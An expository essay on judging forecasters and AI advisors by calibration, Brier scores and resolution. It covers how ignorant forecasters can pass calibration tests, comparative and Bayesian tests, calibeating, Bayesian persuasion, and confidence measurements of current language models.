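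*Belief updating and the demand for information* (2018) reports that people undervalued high-quality information because they responded too little to increases in quality. They also disproportionately preferred information that might give certainty. Such people may pay too much for the specialist, which is certain in a fifth of cases, and too little for the fine advisor.

Users of language models face a harder task, because they often see only an answer and an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o was right. Participants read the model's explanation but did not see the probability it had assigned to its answer.

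| Model | AUROC of the model's own confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were right, and they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Those models are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But the result shows that almost none of the information in an advisor's confidence can reach the user in some cases.

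### What better presentation can repair

One reply is that these are faults in how people use advice, which better presentation or training could correct. Li and Steyvers (2025) provide good evidence for this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They asked 110 people which of four colours was most common among moving dots. In each of 100 trials, people answered, saw an AI's answer and numerical confidence, had a chance to change their answer, and then learned the right one. The researchers assigned people to five AIs that differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

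The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula for an ideal user to each group's average accuracy before advice. This assumes that the user is equally sure of all their own answers.

| AI accuracy | AUROC of AI confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
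| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People used the AI's confidence well, finishing within about four percentage points of the ideal user. The AI with 55% accuracy and very informative confidence helped them significantly more than the AIs with 66% accuracy and AUROCs of 0.89 or less. But these people had a numerical confidence score and constant feedback, which few AI users have.

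The AUROC of 0.99 was also artificial. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for one method of measuring models' confidence, over 30 combinations of model and task. In one of its examples, a model's confidence is well calibrated but so uninformative that the model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Clearer presentation can convey all the information in a model's confidence but can't make that confidence more informative.

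Steyvers and colleagues found that wording can convey some of a model's confidence. They had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people's estimates of how likely the model was to be right were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better alternative, such as looking it up or asking an expert.

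A designer who knew how someone misreads forecasts could also adjust the numbers shown. The overreacting user who treats 70% as 85% would believe roughly 70% if the display showed 61%. The same method can't fully correct underreaction, because a user who moves only halfway from 50% to the displayed forecast would have to see 130% before believing 90%.

### Training people with a miscalibrated AI

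The cell-classification experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether people can learn to express uncertainty by watching an AI. The 300 novices first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction for each instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without help or feedback, and a better Brier score on these raised their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

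Three groups of 100 people saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw them in a different form. The first saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, more than four in five of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only which type of cell the AI predicted.

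| What people saw | Squared calibration error of the AI | People's error before | People's error after | Gain in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same | 3.0 points |
| Cell type only | – | 0.067 | about the same | 2.6 points |

Only the original, miscalibrated probabilities improved people's calibration. The Blackwell order cannot explain this, because the recalibrated probabilities were a relabelling of the original ones and carried the same information apart from rounding. Showing the cell type alone, which was a garbling of both, taught calibration no worse than showing the recalibrated probabilities. The novices initially gave far too many answers near 0% and 100%. The original probabilities were more cautious and showed them a more suitable level of certainty,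 while the recalibrated ones were also nearly always close to 0% or 100%.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* used the Blackwell comparison described earlier to test whether people had also learned which cells were hard to judge. If they had learned this from the AI's probabilities, the integrated distribution curves of their recalibrated judgements should have risen more in the two groups that saw probabilities than in the group that saw only cell types. All three groups' curves rose very slightly, by about the same amount, and remained far below the AI's curve.

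The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers made it by eye and had not planned it. But it agrees with the results for accuracy and resolution. In Foster and Hart's terms, the training improved people's labels but had little effect on how they sorted the cases. The training lasted less than an hour for most people, and nobody retested them later.

The best display for learning may be the wrong one for making decisions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people working with an AI made better decisions when its stated confidence was higher than warranted. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any adjustment made for teaching.

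### When there is no mistake to correct

Neither presentation nor training would help the doctor in the treatment example, who already understands the advice perfectly. Making advice easier to understand can even lower the quality of decisions. Chen and colleagues extend their model to users who must make an effort to interpret the advice. In one example, quality is 3.71 when interpretation takes so much effort that the user ignores the advice and checks independently. When interpretation takes no effort, the user relies on the advice and checks less, and quality falls to 3.47. Quality is slightly lower, at 3.45, when interpretation takes moderate effort, because the user then learns less from the advice but still does little checking.

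The remedy in such cases is to pay the doctor for the checking. Suppose the doctor had to repeat the original checks on every patient the AI called non-severe. Quality would be 0.407, better than with the AI alone (0.300) or the checks alone (0.364). The checks would take up time worth 0.141 to the doctor and raise quality by 0.107, so the doctor will not order them voluntarily. A hospital that cared only about quality could get them done by paying the doctor the difference, 0.034 per patient. But if the doctor's time is worth as much as the model assumes and the hospital counts it in full, that time is worth more than the gain in quality, and stopping the checks is the right decision.

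## Whether a test can expose an advisor that knows nothing

The advisors compared so far have all given honest forecasts. But an advisor competing for business has a reason to look informed even when it isn't. The constant advisor passes a calibration check using only the base rate, and a strategic advisor can pass without knowing the base rate.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days if he can choose his forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that the result took seven years to get from technical report to journal and many editors rejected it, saying it "cannot be true".

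The forecaster has to randomise. If he followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Hart's own proof, from 1995, treats forecasting as a game against this opponent. A forecaster who knew the opponent's plan could become calibrated by announcing the chance of rain it implied each day, even if the plan was partly random. Every plan therefore has a good reply. The forecaster doesn't know the plan, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that he doesn't need to. In a finite game where both players may randomise, if every strategy of one player has a good enough reply, the other player has a single strategy that does as well against all of them. Hart shows that a forecaster who uses N evenly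 spaced forecasts can keep the expected calibration error to at most 1/N after N³ days. This bound is 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and one point after a million.

This proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't say what it is. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple recipe. For each forecast he uses, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more wet days followed it than it implied. Suppose two neighbouring forecasts have these records:

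| Forecast | Days used | Wet days implied | Wet days observed | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the tallies. If the next day is wet, either the first tally worsens to +1.6 or the second improves to −1.5. If it is dry, either the first improves to +0.6 or the second worsens to −2.5. In both cases, the possible improvement largely offsets the possible damage. The sum of the two squared tallies is now 5 and rises on average by about 0.5 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. If a forecaster instead announced 50% every day and every day was wet, the square of the 50% tally would reach t²/4 after t days.

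A suitable pair always exists. A forecast of 0% can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high, so the tally changes sign or equals zero somewhere between them. A finer scale reduces the remaining error by bringing neighbouring forecasts closer together. The method works only if the outcome can't depend on the forecast actually announced. Otherwise, the opponent described above could defeat it.

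Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the forecaster repairs his past record and predicts nothing. They add that calibration is so easy to achieve for yes-or-no events that it shouldn't surprise us in well-known forecasters, though they don't claim that those forecasters hedge on purpose.

### Stricter tests that an impostor can still pass

An evaluator might respond with a harder test, such as checking calibration separately on the days after rain, as in Dawid's example. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that an impostor can pass any test that meets these conditions:

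1. The test rarely rejects the truth. Whatever process generates the outcomes, an advisor who reports its true probabilities fails with probability at most ε.
2. The test makes no use of forecasts for later periods. A decision to reject depends only on the outcomes so far and on what the advisor has forecast up to that point, or would have forecast after other outcomes.
3. The advisor knows the test, or knows the odds with which the evaluator will pick each of several tests.

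Under these conditions, for any δ > 0, an advisor with no knowledge can choose its forecasting rule at random so that it fails the test with probability at most ε + δ, whatever happens. This holds even if the evaluator has unlimited data.

The reasoning extends Hart's. It treats the test as a game that the advisor wins by passing. If the advisor knew how its opponent generated the outcomes, it could report the true probabilities and, by the first condition, pass with probability at least 1 − ε. So the advisor has a good reply to every opponent, and a version of the minimax theorem gives it a single random strategy that works against all of them. The game has no last period, so the theorem could fail without the second condition.

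*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example that needs no game theory. An advisor must say in advance how likely each possible sequence of ten wet or dry days is. It passes if it gave the sequence that occurs a probability above 1/1,024, which is what a fair coin would give. An advisor that knows nothing can pick one sequence at random, call it impossible, and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It fails only if the sequence it picked occurs, so its chance of passing is 99.9%. On most sequences, its daily forecasts would hardly differ from 50%.

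Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers tests that reject the advisor at some definite date or not at all. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, also allows verdicts that depend on the whole infinite record, provided that the test is a Borel function, a technical condition that any test used in practice would satisfy. However, Shmaya's evaluator sees only the forecasts actually made, while Olszewski and Sandroni's may also look at what the advisor would have said after other outcomes, so neither theorem is a special case of the other. Shmaya shows that some non-Borel tests can't be fooled, but his argument relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't help an evaluator in practice.

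Dropping the second condition changes the result. Dekel and Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests can defeat every impostor if the advisor must submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. Few human advisors could supply one, though an evaluator could in principle question a forecasting program about any hypothetical history. Keeping the test secret from the advisor can also help. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy guarantees an impostor some minimum chance, however small, of passing each test that approves true experts at least half the time. But picking a test at random doesn't help if the impostor knows the odds of each test being picked.

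### Using a second advisor as a check

An evaluator with two advisors can use each one to check the other. The cross-calibration test in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) sorts cases by both forecasts at once. If one advisor keeps saying 40% in cases where the other says 30%, at least one of them must fail the test, because the event can't happen in both 40% and 30% of those cases.

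The test can separate advisors that are each perfectly calibrated on their own. Suppose the fine advisor knows everything the coarse advisor knows. When the coarse advisor says 30% and the fine one says 10%, the event happens 10% of the time, so the coarse advisor fails and the fine one passes. If their errors are instead independent, the event happens in about 4.5% of those cases, and both advisors fail because each knows something the other doesn't.

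Feinberg and Stewart prove that an advisor who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such an advisor is present, an impostor can pass only if its forecasts stay close to the truth from some date onwards. Whatever strategy the impostor uses, this could happen only for a set of processes that is very small in a topological sense.

Another comparison uses each advisor's likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn two advisors' likelihoods into a rank by dividing one by the sum of both. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. Over ten days of which five are wet, the first forecaster's likelihood is (0.6 × 0.4)⁵ and the second's is (0.1 × 0.9)⁵.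 The first is about 135 times as large, which gives a rank of 0.993. Both forecasters are wrong, and the rank shows only that the first is closer to the true chance of 50%.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a likelihood test can identify which of two advisors is informed. The evaluator needs no prior knowledge of the process being forecast and can fix the length of the test in advance for any desired precision. The test can fail when the uninformed advisor's forecasts are close to the informed advisor's, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky explain, but a user who then picked the uninformed advisor would lose little.

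Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a second advisor makes such a difference. If a process randomly sets each day's chance of rain at either 10% or 90%, someone who can't see which it picked faces a 50% chance. With only one advisor to test, this process is indistinguishable from a fair coin, and an impostor who says 50% is as right as anyone. An informed rival who announces 10% or 90% beforehand shows that the chance of rain differs from day to day.

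### Narrowing what could be true

With only one advisor, the evaluator can act as the rival. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009), the evaluator starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and updates them to make her own forecasts. The advisor passes if its forecasts end up giving the outcomes a higher likelihood than hers do and don't converge with hers too quickly. Without the second requirement, an impostor could get ahead with a few lucky guesses and then copy the evaluator forever.

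If the evaluator's beliefs are sound, an impostor whose forecasts differ from hers will see his likelihood fall relative to hers. For example, if she gives a 50% chance of rain each day and he gives 60%, one wet day and one dry day together multiply his relative likelihood by 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.96, and over time it falls towards zero. Stewart proves that, by the evaluator's own beliefs, every impostor fails with probability 1, so the test's protection against impostors is only as good as the beliefs she starts with. A true expert fails only if the evaluator would soon have learned the true probabilities unaided, in which case she has little need of an expert. Because the test sometimes rejects a true expert, the impossibility theorems don't apply to it.

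Pomatto keeps the rule that true experts must pass, but applies it only to a set of processes that the evaluator considers possible. He proves that such a set allows a reliable test exactly when some weighted mixture of its processes gives forecasts far from those of every single process in the set. For instance, suppose the evaluator knows that rain is independent from day to day and equally likely every day, but doesn't know how likely. Under any one process in this set, the frequency of rain is certain to settle at one particular value. A mixture that weights all values evenly gives zero probability to settling at that exact value, so the set allows a test. An advisor has to name the chance of rain in advance, and an impostor will usually name a wrong one.

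Olszewski and Sandroni point out that an evaluator who knew enough to make such a strong assumption could estimate the chance of rain from the data without consulting anybody. Weaker assumptions may not be enough to expose an advisor that knows nothing. Their theorem still holds if the evaluator knows only that each day's probability lies in some range, such as 20% to 80%.

This result no longer holds if the evaluator knows that the probability always stays outside a middle range, such as 40% to 60%. This is probably because the impostor hedges by randomising between two forecasts that are close together, and here the nearest forecasts on either side of the gap are 20 points apart. An evaluator can therefore catch more impostors by accepting only advisors whose forecasts stay outside a middle range, but she will also reject an honest advisor that says 50% about a coin toss.

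### Offers that only informed advisors accept

Suppose the evaluator pays the advisor at the start and fines it if a test later rejects its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, for the tests their theorem covers, any terms that attract every informed advisor also attract an advisor that knows nothing, even one that judges the offer by its worst case. This holds however large the fine is.

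Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, find a way around this that works if informed advisors can learn more before they commit. In their example, the advisor receives 250 and must say which of two states will not occur. If that state occurs, the advisor pays 600.

- An impostor can do no better than toss a coin. Its expected payoff is 250 − 600 × 0.5 = −50, so it refuses.
- An expert who also starts at 50% can spend 50 on an investigation that is right three times in four. Its expected payoff is 250 − 600 × 0.25 − 50 = 50, so it accepts.
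- An expert who already gives one of the states a probability of a third or less can name that state without investigating, and expects at least 250 − 200 = 50.

If experts could not investigate, an expert who started at 50% would expect to lose 50, just as the impostor does, so terms generous enough to attract that expert would also attract the impostor. The scheme also depends on impostors judging each choice by its worst case. If an impostor had beliefs of its own that the evaluator couldn't know, no contract would attract every informed advisor and deter every impostor, since an impostor may feel just as sure as an expert.

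### Taking over an advisor's knowledge

The opposite case is an advisor that knows a lot but is badly calibrated. Foster and Hart show in *Calibeating* that anyone who sees its forecasts can correct them as they arrive, without knowing anything about the subject. The correction replaces each forecast with the share of earlier cases with that same forecast in which the event happened.

Suppose wet and dry days alternate, and the forecaster mentioned earlier says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry day. That forecaster has a Brier score of 0.0625. From the third day onwards, the copier replaces these forecasts with 100% and 0%, so its score falls towards zero. In general, the copier beats the advisor's score by an amount that approaches the advisor's squared calibration error. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

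The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes and forecasts, even if an opponent chooses both. If the advisor uses k different forecasts, the copier's excess over its target after t cases is at most

k × (ln t + 1) / t.

With two forecasts, this is 0.016 after 1,000 cases and 0.002 after 10,000. If the advisor never repeats a forecast, the copier has no earlier cases to learn from, and the method fails.

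The simple copier may not be calibrated, so someone else might improve on its forecasts in the same way. Foster and Hart also give a version that is calibrated to any desired precision, which again requires randomising. Neither version loses the advisor's expertise, because the copier uses the forecasts only to sort days into groups, and labels such as "red" and "blue" would work equally well.

Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the full Brier score because calibration error alone is poor evidence of either expertise or ignorance. An ignorant forecaster can remove the error by hedging, and someone who copies an expert's forecasts can remove it from the copies. An expert who hedged to pass a calibration test would have to ignore what he knew about the weather.

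A copier can also learn from several advisors by using the past record of each combination of forecasts. If the coarse and fine advisors' errors are independent, a copier using both approaches the Brier score of 0.147 given earlier for the two combined. Foster and Hart show that the simple method also works for other proper scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score.

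Someone has to know that the correction is happening. Foster and Hart's paper on hedging describes a large online retailer whose old sales model was not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a calibrated and much more accurate model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped buying extra.

### What held-out questions can settle

An evaluator may want to know whether an advisor beats the base rate, whether it knows less than a rival, or whether it knows less than it could or says less than it knows. These questions need different evidence, and the first is easier to answer than the impossibility theorems suggest.

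To test whether an advisor knows anything, the evaluator collects questions whose answers it can't have seen and compares its Brier score with that of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Hedging doesn't help an advisor that knows nothing pass this test. If a fair coin decides each outcome, every forecaster's long-run score is at least about 0.25, even if he randomises his forecasts. A couple of hundred questions would usually be enough to tell the coarse advisor from the one that always gives the base rate.

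The theorems do not apply to this test because it breaks their first condition by failing an expert who truthfully gives every coin toss a 50% chance. A user who already knows the base rate loses nothing when the test fails this expert, since the expert has nothing to add.

A fair benchmark is the best simple rule that the user could have followed without help, which may be better than the base rate. Suppose it rains on 20% of days in one year and 80% in the next. Someone who always gives the two-year base rate of 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who reports the frequency of rain over the past few weeks gets a lower, and so better, score of not much above 0.16, but only by counting recent rainy days.

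To find out whether an advisor knows less than a rival, an evaluator needs forecasts from both, preferably for the same cases. The evaluator can then compare their scores and curves, and use cross-calibration to see whether either advisor has information that the other lacks. But an advisor may beat a rival that is close to useless, so the evaluator still needs the comparison with the base rate.

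### Telling ignorance from chance

Suppose a calibrated advisor says 50% in 1,000 cases and the event happens in 500 of them. The cases may be coin tosses, which nobody could have forecast better, or every outcome may have been settled in advance by something anyone could have seen by looking in the right place. Both can produce the same record, however long the evaluator waits. Stewart distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, which is part of the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove. Forecasts and outcomes alone don't show how much of each there is.

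The same problem arises within any group of cases that share a forecast. Let r be the rate at which the event happens in the group, and let q be the probability that each case deserves given some fuller body of information, such as everything in its file. The values of q average to r, and

r(1 − r) = average of q(1 − q) + average of (q − r)².

The left-hand side is the average squared error of a calibrated group, as before. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even after reading the files. The second is the grouping loss, which measures how much the advisor has lumped together cases that deserve different probabilities. We can learn the sum of these two terms from outcomes, but not the size of each.

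For the coarse advisor's 30% group, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the only further information is the clue that splits the group into 10% and 50% cases, the remaining uncertainty is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17 and the grouping loss is 0.04. If no further information exists, the remaining uncertainty is the full 0.21 and the grouping loss is zero.

An evaluator who has other facts about the cases can estimate part of the grouping loss. She divides the cases that share a forecast by one of those facts and measures how far the subgroups' event rates spread around the whole group's rate. Dawid's check on the days after rain is a simple version of this. Any real difference between the subgroups shows that the forecasts left out something knowable. The estimate is a lower bound because another fact might split the cases further, so finding no difference with the facts at hand doesn't prove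 that only chance is left.

Small subgroups exaggerate the estimated grouping loss. If she divided the coarse advisor's 30% cases into random batches of 25, the batches' rates would vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.21/25 = 0.0084. If she put every case in its own subgroup, each rate would be 0% or 100%, and all 0.21 would look like grouping loss. To correct for this, she can subtract the variance expected from chance, or use half the record to choose which fact to divide the cases by and the other half to measure the difference in rates.

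Even a well-measured grouping loss doesn't show whether the advisor was ignorant of the fact or chose not to use it.

### A calibrated prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion*, a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, gives the standard example of an advisor with something to hide. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the findings truthfully.

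Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant has only a 30% chance of being guilty. A complete investigation leads the judge to convict the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and groups the other 30 with the 30 guilty ones. Exactly half of that group is guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60.

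| Prosecutor's reports | Brier score | Convictions per 100 | Right verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 70 |
| 0% for 40 defendants, 50% for 60 | 0.15 | 60 | 70 |
| 0% for 70 defendants, 100% for 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

The prosecutor's preferred reports are perfectly calibrated and clearly beat the base rate, so they pass both of the easy checks. But a judge who weighs wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally gains nothing from them. Of every 100 verdicts, 70 are right, the same as if the judge ignored the reports and acquitted everyone. The reports contain information that would help a judge with a different threshold, but the prosecutor designed them to stop being useful exactly at this judge's threshold.

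A prosecutor who knew exactly who was guilty could produce the same record of forecasts and outcomes by merging reports, which would withhold information from the judge. An honest prosecutor whose only forensic test clears 40 of every 70 innocent people could also produce that record while telling the judge everything.

Case files might show that the prosecutor's reports leave out useful information. Suppose that 40 of the 60 defendants reported as 50% likely to be guilty left fingerprints at the scene, and that 28 of those 40 are guilty, compared with 2 of the other 20. The guilt rates are then 70% and 10%, and the grouping loss within the 60 is at least (40 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.4²)/60 = 0.08, out of a possible 0.25. The judge could use the fingerprints to reach better verdicts, but someone would have to examine how the prosecutor's office worked to learn whether it had ignored them deliberately.

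An ignorant advisor can also have an interest in what the user does. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) builds on Foster and Vohra's result to work out what such an advisor can guarantee itself while staying calibrated, and compares this with what an informed one can obtain. In the courtroom example, a prosecutor who knew only the base rate could stay calibrated by saying 30% every time, but would get none of the convictions that an informed prosecutor gets by misleading the judge.

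The judge's employer could change the prosecutor's incentives by penalizing a poor Brier score. Over 100 trials, the prosecutor's preferred reports bring 30 more convictions than full disclosure and add 15 to the total squared error. Full disclosure is therefore better for the prosecutor if the penalty per unit of squared error is greater than the value of two convictions. To set that penalty, the employer has to know how much the prosecutor values a conviction. The penalty also doesn't help when an advisor has nothing more to disclose.

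## What measurements of current language models show

A couple of hundred questions would usually be enough to tell the coarse advisor from the constant one, as noted in the previous section. The calculation behind that figure also shows why many published comparisons of language models can't establish which model is better.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose both advisors forecast the same questions. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25, so the coarse advisor has an average lead of 0.04.

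Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that if two forecasts b and p concern an event with probability q, the difference between their squared errors has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Here that is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.0336. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, the lead must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard error. The number of independent questions needed is therefore

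n = 2.80² × 0.0336 / 0.04² ≈ 165.

A one-sided test, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, needs about 130. The same method gives the two-sided figures for other pairs of advisors.

| Comparison | Average lead in Brier score | Variance of the lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine over constant | 0.08 | 0.0352 | 44 |
| Coarse over constant | 0.04 | 0.0336 | 165 |
| Fine over coarse, fine knowing all the coarse advisor knows | 0.04 | 0.0272 | 134 |
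| Fine over coarse, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.0688 | 338 |
| Specialist over coarse, independent errors | 0.01 | 0.0436 | about 3,400 |

Both rows comparing the fine and coarse advisors show the same lead, but the comparison needs two and a half times as many questions if the advisors' errors are unrelated. Ten questions about one election also provide less evidence than ten about separate events, because forecasts about the same election tend to be right or wrong together.

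Resolution is harder to estimate than the Brier score because chance inflates it. Suppose a model's forecasts are pure noise, and an evaluator sorts n of them into K bins. The event should happen at the base rate b in every bin, but in a bin of m cases the observed rate will miss b by luck, with variance b(1 − b)/m. The bin's weight is m/n, so each bin adds b(1 − b)/n to the measured resolution. The evaluator measures distances from the observed base rate, which moves with the bins and removes one of these K contributions. The expected resolution of pure noise is therefore

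(K − 1) × b(1 − b) / n.

With ten bins, 300 questions and a base rate of 50%, luck is expected to add 9 × 0.25 / 300 = 0.0075 to measured resolution, nearly a fifth of the coarse advisor's true resolution. Luck also inflates the measured squared calibration error, and the two distortions cancel when the terms are combined into the Brier score. It is therefore safer to compare Brier scores first and to subtract the expected noise from any resolution figure.

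*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) decomposes the Brier scores of four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but its figures for Opus are inconsistent. A squared calibration error of 0.010, a resolution of 0.003 and a base-rate uncertainty of 0.211 would give a Brier score of 0.218, but the paper reports 0.102. If the other figures are right, the resolution must be about 0.12, so the table can't support the conclusion that Opus hardly distinguishes between cases. The questions also closed in 2023 and 2024, before or around the end of the models' training data, so the exercise tested memory more than forecasting.

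### When the event is the model's own answer

When models judge their own answers, the base rates usually differ, which makes the models' confidence hard to compare. Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions.

- Model A gets 900 right and gives every answer 90%.
- Model B gets 500 right. It gives 90% to half of its answers and 10% to the rest.
- Model C gets 800 right. It gives 100% to half of its answers and 60% to the rest.

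All three are perfectly calibrated. The last two columns show what each is worth to a user who can accept or reject each answer.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Value at t = 0.5 | Value at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

B knows less about the subject than A, although its AUROC makes it look much better informed. Half of B's answers are wrong, so there is more uncertainty for its confidence to reduce. A starts with an uncertainty of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 about its answers, and its confidence removes none of it. B starts with 0.25 and its confidence removes 0.16, which also leaves 0.09, so the two have equal Brier scores.

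Comparing models by the user's payoff is fairer. As in the earlier threshold decisions, accepting an answer has a payoff of 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong, and rejecting it has a payoff of 0. If a calibrated model gives its answers confidence c, the user's expected payoff is E[(c − t)⁺], averaged over all the questions. For a miscalibrated model, the evaluator can use the actual payoffs from the answers the user would have accepted. This scores every model on the same questions with the same payoffs, and the user's threshold determines how much accuracy and confidence each count.

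A is more useful than B at every threshold below 0.9, and above that neither is useful. C is more useful than A at thresholds above 0.8, where a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. A user with a threshold that high accepts only the 500 answers that C is certain of. An evaluator who wants to compare the models' knowledge instead of their usefulness could show them all the same set of answers and ask each model for the probability that each answer is right, so that all the models are judging the same events.

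Ghosh and colleagues had five small Qwen2.5 models decide whether to answer questions or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 2/3. The models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, so passing is inconsistent with the stated confidence. Across all questions, stated confidence and the decision to answer were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07. A developer who plans to let a model decline questions should therefore score its decisions to decline, since its stated confidence may be a poor guide to them.

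### Equal calibration, unequal information

These difficulties disappear when an evaluator compares several confidence signals for one model's answers, because every signal concerns the same events. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two signals described in the opening section, stated confidence (here chosen from five verbal labels) and agreement among sampled answers. A third signal came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model begins to answer.

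Over all the test questions, the expected calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The gap between best and worst was well within the range of chance. However, these figures aren't directly comparable, because each signal was available for a different set of questions. The figures in the opening section came from the 842 questions that had all three signals, and the table adds the probe and the Brier scores.

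| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ranking by calibration is the exact reverse of the ranking by resolution, and the ranking by Brier score agrees with the one by resolution. Chance can't explain much of this, because with ten bins and 842 questions, pure noise would produce a resolution of only about 0.002.

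The figure for stated confidence may still be too high. The matched questions come from ten combinations of model and test, some much harder than others, and the researchers calibrated the signals separately within each combination. A signal that gave every question in a combination the same number would therefore still show some resolution, because average accuracy differs between combinations. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 before this calibration to 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to those differences. They don't report how much resolution was left within each combination. Agreement has the practical drawback of needing about ten times as much computation.

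In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show how little calibration can guarantee. They generated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and drew each question's chance of being answered correctly uniformly from 0 to 100%. They scored four ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence assigned to an answer | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
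|---|---|---|---|
| 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| The question's own chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% or 0%, drawn at random with the question's own chance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The 50% method is again the constant advisor. The random method has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, but it is more informative than the constant because it assigns 100% confidence more often to easy questions. Its answers are right two thirds of the time when marked 100% and one third of the time when marked 0%. Changing those labels to two thirds and one third would improve its Brier score to 0.22.

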